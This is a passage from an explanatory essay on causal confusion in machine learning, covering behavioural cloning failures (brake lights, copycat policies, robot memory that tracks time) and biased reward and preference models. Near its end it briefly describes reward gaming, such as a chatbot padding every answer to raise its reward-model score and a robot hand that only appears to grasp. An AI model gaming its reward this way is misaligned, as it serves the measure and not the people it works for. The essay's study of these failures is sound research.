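If such a set exists, a policy that copies P(action | Z) is certain to match the expert's results. If none exists, no policy can match them in every situation that fits the graph.

The motorway example fails. The tail light affects both the action and the score, and nothing in the footage blocks the path between them:

action ← tail light → score

Now suppose that drivers still react to the light but the score depends only on the traffic and the driver's action. Erasing the arrow from the light to the score leaves this path:

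action ← tail light ← traffic → score

This graph passes the test because the footage records the traffic, which blocks the path. The clone still has no access to the light, so it will react at the wrong moments. But in any given traffic conditions, it takes each action as often as the drivers do, and the timing no longer affects the score.

Giving a learner more information can make a successful imitation fail. In another test on simulated driving data, the learner could also see whether the car to the left was braking. That car's driver was responding to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affected the score. The expert ignored the weather, but it indirectly influenced the speed of a clone that used the neighbour's braking. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each policy's distribution of scores and the expert's. It was 0.002 for a policy that used only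 the speed of the car ahead and 0.29 for one that also used the neighbour's braking.

Developers can't infer the causal graph from the recordings, so the guarantee depends on how well they know the task. Imitation can still succeed when the graph fails the test, because the frequencies in a particular dataset sometimes identify a policy that works. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the analysis to sequences of decisions.

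### Answers the writer knew and the model didn't

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example answers. A person who knows that a minor composer was born in 1871 simply writes the date. If the model never learned that date, its best imitation is a plausible year in the same assured tone. The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes the argument with a formula, in which h is what the writer knew and the model didn't:

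P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) P(h)

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then writing like someone who knows that h is true. A model that assigns equal probability to 20 birth years, one of which is correct, will be wrong 95% of the time and sound certain every time. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a similar explanation in a talk that The Decoder covered.

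Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They split example answers into individual claims and asked the model five questions about each claim before fine-tuning. A claim counted as known if the model's replies supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but differing in the share of factual claims the model already knew. Finally, they asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

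| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The last column leaves out refusals, but much of the higher accuracy of the model trained on known claims may still come from skipping obscure people. That model also gave the fewest correct facts in total. But its refusals are informative, because all three training sets contained the same number of refusals. It apparently learned to refuse when it lacked the facts, while the models trained on answers in which half or more of the claims were unknown answered almost everything.

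A drawback of this caution is that, in the paper's main comparison, a model trained on answers stripped of unknown claims also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing. Later stages of training can also make a model refuse more often, even without such editing. OLMo 3, another open model, refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after ordinary fine-tuning and 229 after further training on preferences and automatically checked tasks. The share of correct claims in the biographies it did write rose from 31% to 52%.

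*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts it reliably recalled and 8,000 it never got right, then tested it on other facts it had reliably recalled. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

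To tell the explanations apart, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If fine-tuning on unknown facts only taught the model to guess, both kinds should reduce its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. But with a million invented places, the realistic names reduced accuracy by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4.

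This is good evidence against learned guessing as the main cause of the errors Kaplan and colleagues measured. But they counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Biographies of obscure people also test facts a model never learned, and interference with stored facts is a less plausible explanation for errors there. Learned guessing and interference could both cause errors, and they call for different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. This protects what the model had already learned but doesn't teach it to say when it doesn't know something.

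Training a model on correct but unfamiliar text doesn't always make it less accurate overall. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports tests of three chat models on biographies, plots and medical terms. Training on Wikipedia text raised accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and topic, though sometimes only slightly. Some of the gain may come from brevity, since one model made about 63 claims per biography before this training and 10 afterwards. Training that model on its own writing worked better still, once the researchers had used its internal activity to identify and remove doubtful claims. Its accuracy on biographies reached 77%, compared with 55% after training on the Wikipedia text, even though its own writing contained more errors.

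Earlier work supports this. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that Ghosal and colleagues found in 2024 that models fine-tuned on widely known facts tended to be more accurate than those fine-tuned on obscure ones. But fine-tuning can't be the only source of false statements. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents a theorem that a model with well-calibrated probabilities after initial training will already make up some false statements, and says that later training reduces the number.

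### Whether a long history fills the gap

A learner can sometimes work out what the expert saw. A car slows soon after its tail light comes on, so a few seconds of drone footage may reveal almost as much as the light itself. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion has little effect when the learner can infer enough about the hidden facts from its observations.

Much of the information in an expert's history comes from the expert's own actions. Someone who watches the expert pull arm 3 of the slot machine three times in a row can be 98% sure that it is the best arm, even without seeing the payouts. If the learner makes the same three pulls, its choices provide no such evidence, because it lacks the expert's knowledge. A policy trained on long recordings can therefore come to depend on clues that disappear once it acts for itself. It then has only the clues in how the world responds,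 which may come too late. The first box has to be opened before there is any response, and a hospital has to decide whether to admit a patient before it knows how the illness will develop.

Shao and colleagues give a limit on how far a learner can fall behind the expert in total reward over a task of T steps:

gap ≤ T²(cνε + 2δ)

The first term covers errors in learning. More data can reduce ε, the fitting error, while c and ν depend on the noise and on how hard it is to separate that noise from the expert's intentions. The second term, δ, measures the difference between what the expert saw and what can be inferred from the history. If everything the expert saw can be inferred from the history, δ is zero and the learner can come close to the expert. Otherwise, more recordings of the same kind don't reduce δ.

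Noise can prevent a learner from using even an informative history. Shao and colleagues tested this on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed. The expert could see the target speed, but it was missing from the recordings. Each learner had 40 recordings of 500 steps. In the pricing task, cloning performed close to random with or without the full history. A method that corrected for the noise but ignored the information about demand in the history did better, and a method that corrected for the noise and used that information did best. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because it then had to rely on older history, which contained little information about current demand.

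If the model is missing a fact, such as the composer's birth year, a longer conversation won't help unless someone mentions it or the model can look it up. The model can still learn to recognise that it lacks the date, and the refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment suggest that whether it does depends on which facts the example answers contain.

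## Taking an effect of an action for its cause

Too much information can harm a policy trained to imitate an expert, as can too little. Records of demonstrations often contain effects of the expert's own actions, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and a policy that relies on them mistakes these effects for causes. When success leads to a behaviour, as it often does, a learner can also mistake the behaviour for the cause of the success.

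### Brake lights and traded queens

The brake light comes from an illustration by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Engineers train two driving systems on the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, including the light. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the system without the dashboard drives well on the road. The true order of events is:

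pedestrian → braking → brake light

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian keeps braking for a while, so the brake light is already on in every image of braking after the first. The light therefore predicts braking almost perfectly and fails only when braking begins. A system that has learned to brake only when the light is on will never start braking when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only if the system brakes.

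An intervention would reveal the error. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

In chess, success can produce a behaviour. Players who are ahead in material tend to trade pieces, because an extra piece matters more when fewer pieces remain. Suppose that in a library of 1,000 games, trading queens makes no difference to the result.

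| Position at move 20 | Games | Share that trade queens | Share won, with or without a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piece ahead | 200 | 80% | 90% |
| Not ahead | 800 | 20% | 40% |

Players won 65% of the 320 games in which they traded queens and 43% of the 680 in which they did not. Trading seems to raise the win rate by 22 percentage points, but it has no effect on the result. A program that ranked moves by these win rates would trade queens even when it was losing, which in real chess usually makes its position worse.

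The final result can't cause an earlier trade. The lead at move 20 caused the trade and also made the win likely. A learner that compares only players with the same lead will find no difference in win rate between those who traded and those who didn't. It can make this comparison because the lead is visible on the board. The comparison is harder when the record is vague about timing, as when a table of companies lists lavish offices beside high profits without showing which came first.

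A behavioural clone avoids this mistake, since it doesn't rank moves by their results. Its weakness is the brake light.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the brake-light failure in five simulated tasks. These were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, the researchers trained one set of policies with the expert's previous action as an input and another set without it. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number among the inputs, and the comparison policies received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, it was a small digit on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

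All the policies predicted the expert's held-out actions with almost no error. Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action predicted held-out moves better than the others but played worse.

The researchers added the misleading input themselves, so these experiments show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with the car's recent positions as input and some without.

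| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policies with history predicted human driving better than those without it, but drove only about half as far. The collision counts varied so much that their difference is weak evidence on its own, but other researchers had reported for years that adding history made cloned drivers worse. To address the problem, De Haan and colleagues searched for the true causes by intervention, which requires letting the policy act or asking the expert more questions.

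### A policy that repeats itself

A driver's recent history can harm learning even though it contains useful facts, such as how fast the car ahead is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of this harm to the "copycat problem", which arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from the history. Two successive camera images are often enough to do this, because they show whether the car moved.

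Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the driver repeats the previous action in 950 of them. A policy that always repeats the previous action is 95% accurate on both the training data and held-out data. Its 50 errors occur where the driver reacted to something, such as a traffic light turning green. When this policy drives, it repeats its own previous action, so a stopped car never starts. Autonomous driving researchers call this the inertia problem.

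Training will not necessarily settle on copying, because a policy that understood the road could be more accurate still. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, offer a rule of thumb. Training favours copying over the policy that drives best if the following holds:

share of steps where the action changes < error of the best-driving policy on the recordings

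In the example, copying disagrees with the driver in 5% of steps. A policy that watches the road but disagrees in 6% of steps, perhaps because it brakes slightly earlier, fits the recordings less well, so training favors copying. The rule explains why copying is more likely when actions rarely change and when images are hard to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that outcome, since a third policy might both drive well and fit the recordings better than copying.

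In the 2020 study, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots to test whether clones copy their own previous actions in practice. Each policy saw the positions of the robot's joints at two successive moments but not their speeds. The researchers trained a small network to predict the clone's next action from its previous nine actions alone, and did the same for the expert. A clone that copies its previous actions should be easier to predict than the expert, and on all six robots it was. On the Hopper robot, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone.

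On robots where the clone was especially predictable compared with the expert, the clone tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the last movement instead of bending. Some clones of a running robot never started to move. These cases fit the diagnosis, but the predictability score can't prove it, because a robot that has fallen for another reason is also easy to predict.

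Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) later tested the cause directly in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, using CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They picked out moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, then replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The road ahead was unchanged, but an ordinary clone with access to past images now chose to stop in 41% of cases.

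### Three remedies that need only the recordings

Developers can make copying harder without collecting new data, for example by hiding past motion from the policy. The crudest version randomly blanks out earlier images during training. Wen and colleagues' 2020 method is more selective. An encoder network condenses the history into features, and the policy predicts the next action from them. A second network learns to recover the previous action from the same features, and training penalizes the encoder when the second network succeeds.

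If the encoder removed everything related to the previous action, it would also remove most of what the policy needs, because the next action is usually the same as the previous one. The researchers therefore also give the rival the expert's next action. Removing information that the two actions share then no longer improves the encoder's training score, so the encoder removes only what is specific to the previous action.

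On Hopper, the full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A version that used only the rival network reached 683, even though its error in predicting the expert's held-out actions was about ten times that of the ordinary clone. On a simulated humanoid, the full method raised the reward only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. The researchers report that the improvement was not yet significant when policies learned from images.

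Another remedy gives more weight to steps where the expert's action changes. In the 2021 study, Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone. Where this network makes a large error, the expert was probably reacting to something, so they give that step more weight when they train the policy. In the example with 1,000 steps, counting each of the 50 changes five times raises the error of copying from 5% to 21%. A policy whose errors are spread evenly still has an error of 6%, which is now lower than the error of copying.

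In CARLA's densest traffic, a policy that saw only the current image and the car's speed completed 43% of drives. Adding past images lowered this to 33%, and the weighting brought it back to 43%. Past images therefore gave no net improvement even with the weighting, probably because the speed reading already supplied most of the useful information in them. Without the speed reading, the success rates were 9% with one image, 26% with past images, and 37% with past images and weighting.

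When the weights were too large, the policy sometimes failed even to stay in its lane, because ordinary driving had little influence on training. The method could also emphasise mistakes in the recordings, since a driver's random twitch looks like a reaction.

To remedy this, Chuang and colleagues train one part of their network to predict, from the history, the next action minus the previous one. When the driver simply continues, this change is zero, so knowing the previous action is much less helpful. A second part takes the first part's learned features, along with the current image, and predicts the action itself. The second part can't adjust those features during training, which stops it from reintroducing the shortcut. Both parts are necessary. When the researchers drove the car with only the first part, by adding its predicted change to the previous action, every drive failed.

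Chuang and colleagues compared the remedies on 100 drives in dense traffic, without a speed reading. They ran the frozen-image test on three of the methods.

| Training method | Successful drives | Wrong stops with frozen images |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | Not tested |
| Past images, ordinary cloning | 34.1 | 40.9% |
| Past images randomly blanked out | 35.6 | Not tested |
| Rival network | 31.2 | Not tested |
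| More weight on changes | 41.9 | 23.0% |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 | 16.2% |

The two methods that reduced wrong stops also improved driving, which is good evidence that copying caused many of the failures. But even the best method failed about half the time and stopped wrongly in one case in six.

All three remedies depend on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each known kind of causal confusion has needed its own fix, unless developers pay to ask the expert again, which is the general remedy. It also points out that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind works on another.

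According to the same paper, some researchers deny that these failures are causal confusion and blame feedback, the distribution shift that a policy's own actions create. Feedback explains why a car that stops once by mistake never restarts. But the frozen-image test suggests that feedback is not the whole explanation, because the policy made a wrong decision before its own mistakes had changed its situation.

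### Policies that forget what they just did

Newer robot policies can have the opposite problem. The clones in the copying experiments were mostly regression policies, which output a single best guess at the next action. Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions. A diffusion policy can represent several ways of doing a task, while a regression policy tends to average them.

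Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared the two types on three simulated tasks. Like Wen and colleagues, they trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and then calculated a ratio:

predictability ratio = prediction error on the expert's actions / prediction error on the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means that the policy is more repetitive than the expert, which suggests copying. Regression policies scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored roughly 0.01 to 0.1. The diffusion policies could see a long history, but their actions depended too little on what they had just done.

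The proposed remedy, past-token prediction, reverses the advice to hide the past. During training, the policy has to reconstruct past actions as well as predict the next ones, which forces it to retain information from the history. In use, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot actually did. Choosing among five candidates instead of taking the first raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

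Torne and colleagues varied how many past actions the policy had to reconstruct. As the number rose from none to 8 to 16, the predictability ratio moved closer to the expert's and success rates rose. This is stronger evidence than the low ratio alone, because both results changed when the researchers changed the training. They also tested four tasks on real robots, such as transferring exactly two scoops or replacing one mug with another. Policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with history but without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. Adding past-token prediction raised the average success rate to 70%.

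### When each failure appears

The number of future actions that a policy must predict at once partly explains the difference. If an expert repeats the previous action 95% of the time, the action stays the same for 10 steps about 60% of the time, but for 50 steps only about 8%. Copying the previous action is therefore a poor way to predict a long sequence.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed between trials, so it needed to keep track of how many it had pressed. The researchers tried to read this count from the policy's internal features. Their error was 7.2 times as large on the robot's own attempts as on expert recordings for policies trained to predict 10 actions, and 2.9 times as large for those trained to predict 50. Policies trained to predict 50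 actions did better even when they carried out only 10 before predicting again, so the benefit came from what they had learned and not just from making fewer decisions.

Forgetting matters most when the current image leaves several actions plausible and choosing the right one requires knowing the past. A robot that has added one scoop may see the same scene as one that has added two. Reconstructing past actions helps if those actions show how far the task has progressed, but they don't always. In one of Sobol Mark and colleagues' tests, a robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl. Its arm pulls away from the pile in the same way whether or not the gripper has caught anything, so that motion doesn't show whether the robot has picked up a handful.

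| Real-robot task | History only | With past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a mug | 5% | 40% |
| Stacking puzzle | 21% | 52% |
| Marshmallows | 25% | 35% |
| Searching drawers for a key | 0% | 0% |

Sobol Mark and colleagues also trained the password policy to report exactly how many buttons had been pressed so far, which should have been ideal. It became more accurate on expert recordings, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. The researchers blame a lack of coverage in the recordings. Experts rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few mistakes and recoveries, and the policy had learned to count using clues that held only in smooth performances.

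An alternative is to show the policy fewer past images. A separate model that understands images and text picks out key events, such as a button press or an opened drawer, and the policy sees only those moments and the present. A fumbled attempt and a smooth one then look much alike. This method averaged 54% on the four real tasks, compared with 32% for past-token prediction. However, somebody must define the key events for each task, and the model that detects them takes several seconds to respond.

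Hiding the past and reconstructing it are opposite remedies, so developers need to know which problem they have. They can check quickly with the predictability ratio, as long as they calculate it from the policy's own attempts and not from its predictions on the recordings.

### Robots that mistake time for progress

Vision-language-action models are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most have acted on the current image alone, but developers are now adding memory. A short memory can help. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one such model its last eight readings of the robot's position and gripper. Success on 20 multi-stage kitchen tasks rose from 28% to 39%. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 31%, so most of the gain came from information about recent movement.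 Much longer histories, of up to 96 readings, reduced success on simpler tasks, especially those involving knobs and switches. Most of these comparisons are based on a single training run.

Memory can also bring back the brake-light mistake in a new form. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a model that had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory held 32 images, spaced evenly over the attempt and labelled with the time. Work takes time, so time passes as the count rises:

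repetitions completed → time elapsed

In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases. The model had learned to infer the count from elapsed time. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, its successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50. Nearly all the failures happened because it pressed the button too early. All 16 successes were on trials that required only one repetition.

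The researchers identified the cause with two further interventions. When the robot paused but they kept the pause out of its memory, success returned almost to normal, so the interruption itself was harmless. When they left out the pauses and ran the time labels at 1.5 times the true speed, successes fell to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. Labels running at half speed made the robot do extra repetitions.

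Removing the time labels did not solve the problem. A model trained without them still succeeded only 21 times out of 50 when it paused, because images of the pause took up space in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data did not solve it either, and made the model worse at counting when it wasn't interrupted. Reorganising the memory around events instead of time recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining.

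An ordinary test would have missed this, since the model succeeded in 47 of 50 trials without pauses. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) found a similar gap in a different robot policy. The robot had to return a block to the tray it came from, and succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials. The researchers then created 64 pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same scene but called for different trays. Changing the memory changed the robot's movement in every pair, but both memories reliably led towards the correct tray in only 20 pairs.

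Some large models do well with memory and no special protection against copying. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a few recent images and a written summary of earlier events, and can carry out tasks lasting up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen. The researchers suggest that its large and varied training data may explain why it needed no remedy for copying. But that data also included robots' own attempts and human corrections, which supply some of the mistakes and recoveries that expert demonstrations lack. The written summary also discards most details of the past. Both the content of the data and the loss of detail could therefore have contributed as much to the system's success as the amount of data.

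## Preference data shaped by who is asked and what is shown

A reward model is trained on people's choices, which depend on who was asked and which options they saw. If the people who ask certain questions also have unusual tastes, the model can learn those tastes as if everyone shared them. It can also learn to reward length if good answers are nearly always long. In both cases, it can still predict the recorded choices well.

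### When a choice frequency has a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison as a small experiment in which a person sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′. The outcome L is 1 if the person chooses y and 0 if they choose y′. L(x; y, y′) denotes the choice the person would make if shown that combination, whether or not they ever see it. Developers want to know the average of L(x; y, y′) over people for any combination a chatbot might produce. Three assumptions let them estimate that average from the data.

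- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make when shown that combination.
- No hidden confounding: the combinations people see are unrelated to how they would choose.
- Overlap: every combination has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′]

The left side is the result of an intervention that shows the combination to everyone, and the right side is a share that developers can count. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts that share into a difference between two scores.

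Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of confounding is a chatbot whose users include medical experts. Experts ask more technical questions than other people do, and they also like technical answers more:

expertise → technical question

expertise → preference for a technical answer

Suppose experts are 10% of users but ask 90% of the technical questions. Offered a technical answer and a plain one, experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. Then:

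P(technical answer chosen | technical question) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(technical answer chosen | do(technical question)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The 74% prediction is correct as long as the same people keep asking. It fails when a hospital offers the chatbot to patients, who ask technical questions about their own diagnoses and get answers written for doctors.

If the records show who is an expert, developers can fit each group's preferences separately. This requires overlap within each group, so some non-experts must have asked technical questions.

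Strict overlap is impossible for text, because nearly every prompt and answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to features such as accuracy, tone and length. If a set of features captures everything that affects people's choices, the data only has to include every combination of those features. But some combinations are rare, such as answers that are both complete and short, or informal answers to work questions.

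### Two qualities that rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the harm from weak overlap using UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on the texts and choices without the scores. The training sets differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. They tested each model on new examples with the same correlation as its training set, and on examples with a negative correlation.

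| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would see almost no problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

If the two qualities always rose and fell together, a reward for truthfulness alone would rank every pair as the true reward does, and no amount of data could distinguish the two rewards. At a correlation of 0.9, the rewards still rank some pairs differently, so more data of the same kind could eventually determine the weights. Most of the new pairs, however, would be uninformative.

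### When people's aims decide their prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment removed overlap completely. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic with two parts. In one part, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the dataset treats the less harmful answer as preferred. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every pair of answers had a judgement on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

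The researchers varied how often a user's aim matched the type of prompt in the training data, from half the time to always. They then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as predicting which answer a person seeking helpfulness would choose for a provocative prompt. When aim and prompt type always matched in training, every model scored below 55% on these cases, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved with more mismatches in the training data.

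They compared three designs, all of which received the user's aim as an input. The simplest treated it as one more piece of text. Another extracted a shared set of features from the prompt and answer, then scored them with a separate output for each aim. The third, the adversarial model, added a rival network that tried to guess the aim from the shared features. Training minimised:

error in predicting choices − λ × error of the rival

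Like the adversarial network that Wen and colleagues used to discourage copying, this one pushes the model to discard certain information, in this case signs of the prompt's type. Using separate outputs improved accuracy on mismatched cases, and adding the adversarial network improved it further, especially when confounding was strong. When the training data had no mismatched cases, even the adversarial model failed.

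The method also requires data on each user's aim, which ordinary chat logs don't record. And it may discard useful information, because the right response can depend on the type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar themselves point out that the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story. A model can't learn this difference if it can't distinguish the two tasks.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

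Random prompts and perfect overlap would still leave a problem if people disagree. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two groups choosing between an option and an alternative worth 0 to everyone. Suppose 70% of people value the option at +1 and 30% value it at −4, on the Bradley-Terry scale. Its average value is:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

People in the first group choose the option 73.1% of the time, and people in the second group choose it 1.8% of the time. The share of all choices in its favour is:

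0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

To fit this 52%, a standard reward model gives the option a score of ln(0.517/0.483), or about +0.07, so it ranks the option above the alternative even though the option's average value is lower. If the minority valued the option at −100, its average value would fall to −29.3, but it would still be chosen 51% of the time and get a positive score.

The reward model predicts the choices correctly, since the option really would win 52% of the time if shown to everyone. The error comes from reading the score as an average of people's values. A choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly, and someone who already rejects an option 98% of the time can hardly reject it more often, however strongly they dislike it. Aouad and colleagues prove for a simple case that standard fitting gives more weight to people whose choices vary more, so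 people with firm preferences count for less.

Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. A majority vote would pick the same option, by 70 to 30. Aouad and colleagues instead want the average value, following a long tradition in welfare economics. This requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and they note that pairwise choices can't, in general, reveal the average.

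The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, fits scores that agree with as many choices as possible, regardless of how close each prediction was. This recovers the right ranking if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. In the example they are not, and the sign estimator also ranks the option that wins most choices first.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and asked how likely that person would be to prefer each of two chatbot responses. Standard fitting misidentified the population's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so on about 8%. The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. It has not yet been tested on a real population with a small group that objects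 strongly.

### Length, format and the limits of more data

Reward models can also go wrong when everyone agrees on which option is better, if an irrelevant feature accompanies the preferred option. In an early study, Tien and colleagues (2023) found that reward models trained on comparisons of robot behaviour often relied on such features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward for redness fits the data perfectly. A robot that learns this reward will prefer a small red box to a large blue one.

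In chatbots, the best-known feature of this kind is length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, cite earlier findings that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. They also tested format directly, using pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They inserted small blue diamond emojis so that the safe answer nearly always had more. A small Llama model trained on 5,000 such pairs identified the safe answer in 96% of new pairs with the same pattern. When the researchers assigned the emojis at random, its accuracy fell to 71%. Because they planted the pattern themselves, the test shows how readily a model picks up a format cue, but not how common such cues are.

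The way developers produce the answers can also create cues. If one strong model writes all the preferred answers and one weak model writes all the rejected ones, any habit of the strong model, such as frequent use of bullet points, predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such data is more likely to contain misleading features than answers from a varied pool of models. In its tests on a small open model, training on answers from a single pair of models raised the model's scores for separating preferred from rejected answers, without a matching improvement in the model itself.

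"Length bias" can mean two things. Length may merely accompany what people like, because complete answers tend to be longer. Or people may like length itself, and choose a padded answer over a concise one with the same content. Researchers could distinguish the two by padding randomly chosen answers. If people then chose the padded answers more often, length would be a cause of their choices, and a reward model that perfectly captured the causes of those choices would still reward length. The problem would be treating people's approval as the goal, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object.

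Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask whether more data removes the bias when length only accompanies quality. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, using the same Bradley-Terry curve. In a simplified version of DPO, they show that a misleading feature generally keeps some weight even with unlimited data, either because preferred answers have more of it on average or because it correlates with features that matter.

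This conclusion also requires that length carry information about quality that the model can't get from other features. This is usually true because judging whether an answer is correct is harder than measuring its length. If choices followed the Bradley-Terry curve in the features that matter, and the model measured those features perfectly, unlimited data would reduce the weight on length to zero.

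Suppose people always choose the better of two answers. The model's own reading of the content points to the better answer 80% of the time, length points to it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best-fitting scores are then:

advantage in content = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

advantage in length = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

More data of the same kind only makes these two numbers more precise, and they are the right numbers for predicting choices in that data. But once developers train a chatbot to score well, it can gain 0.85 in score by padding every answer. The reward model predicts that the padded version will beat an equally good short one 70% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

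### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so it can't say which feature decided it. Hwang and colleagues add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a direction in a space of features, and a trainable network places each recording of robot behaviour in the same space. The reward then splits into two parts:

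reward = part along the reason + part unrelated to the reason

Training requires the part along the reason to predict the choice. It also penalizes differences between the two recordings in the unrelated part, so that this part can't explain the choice.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the correct behaviour. These are the results for models that learned from camera images:

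| Training method | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, each task alone | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
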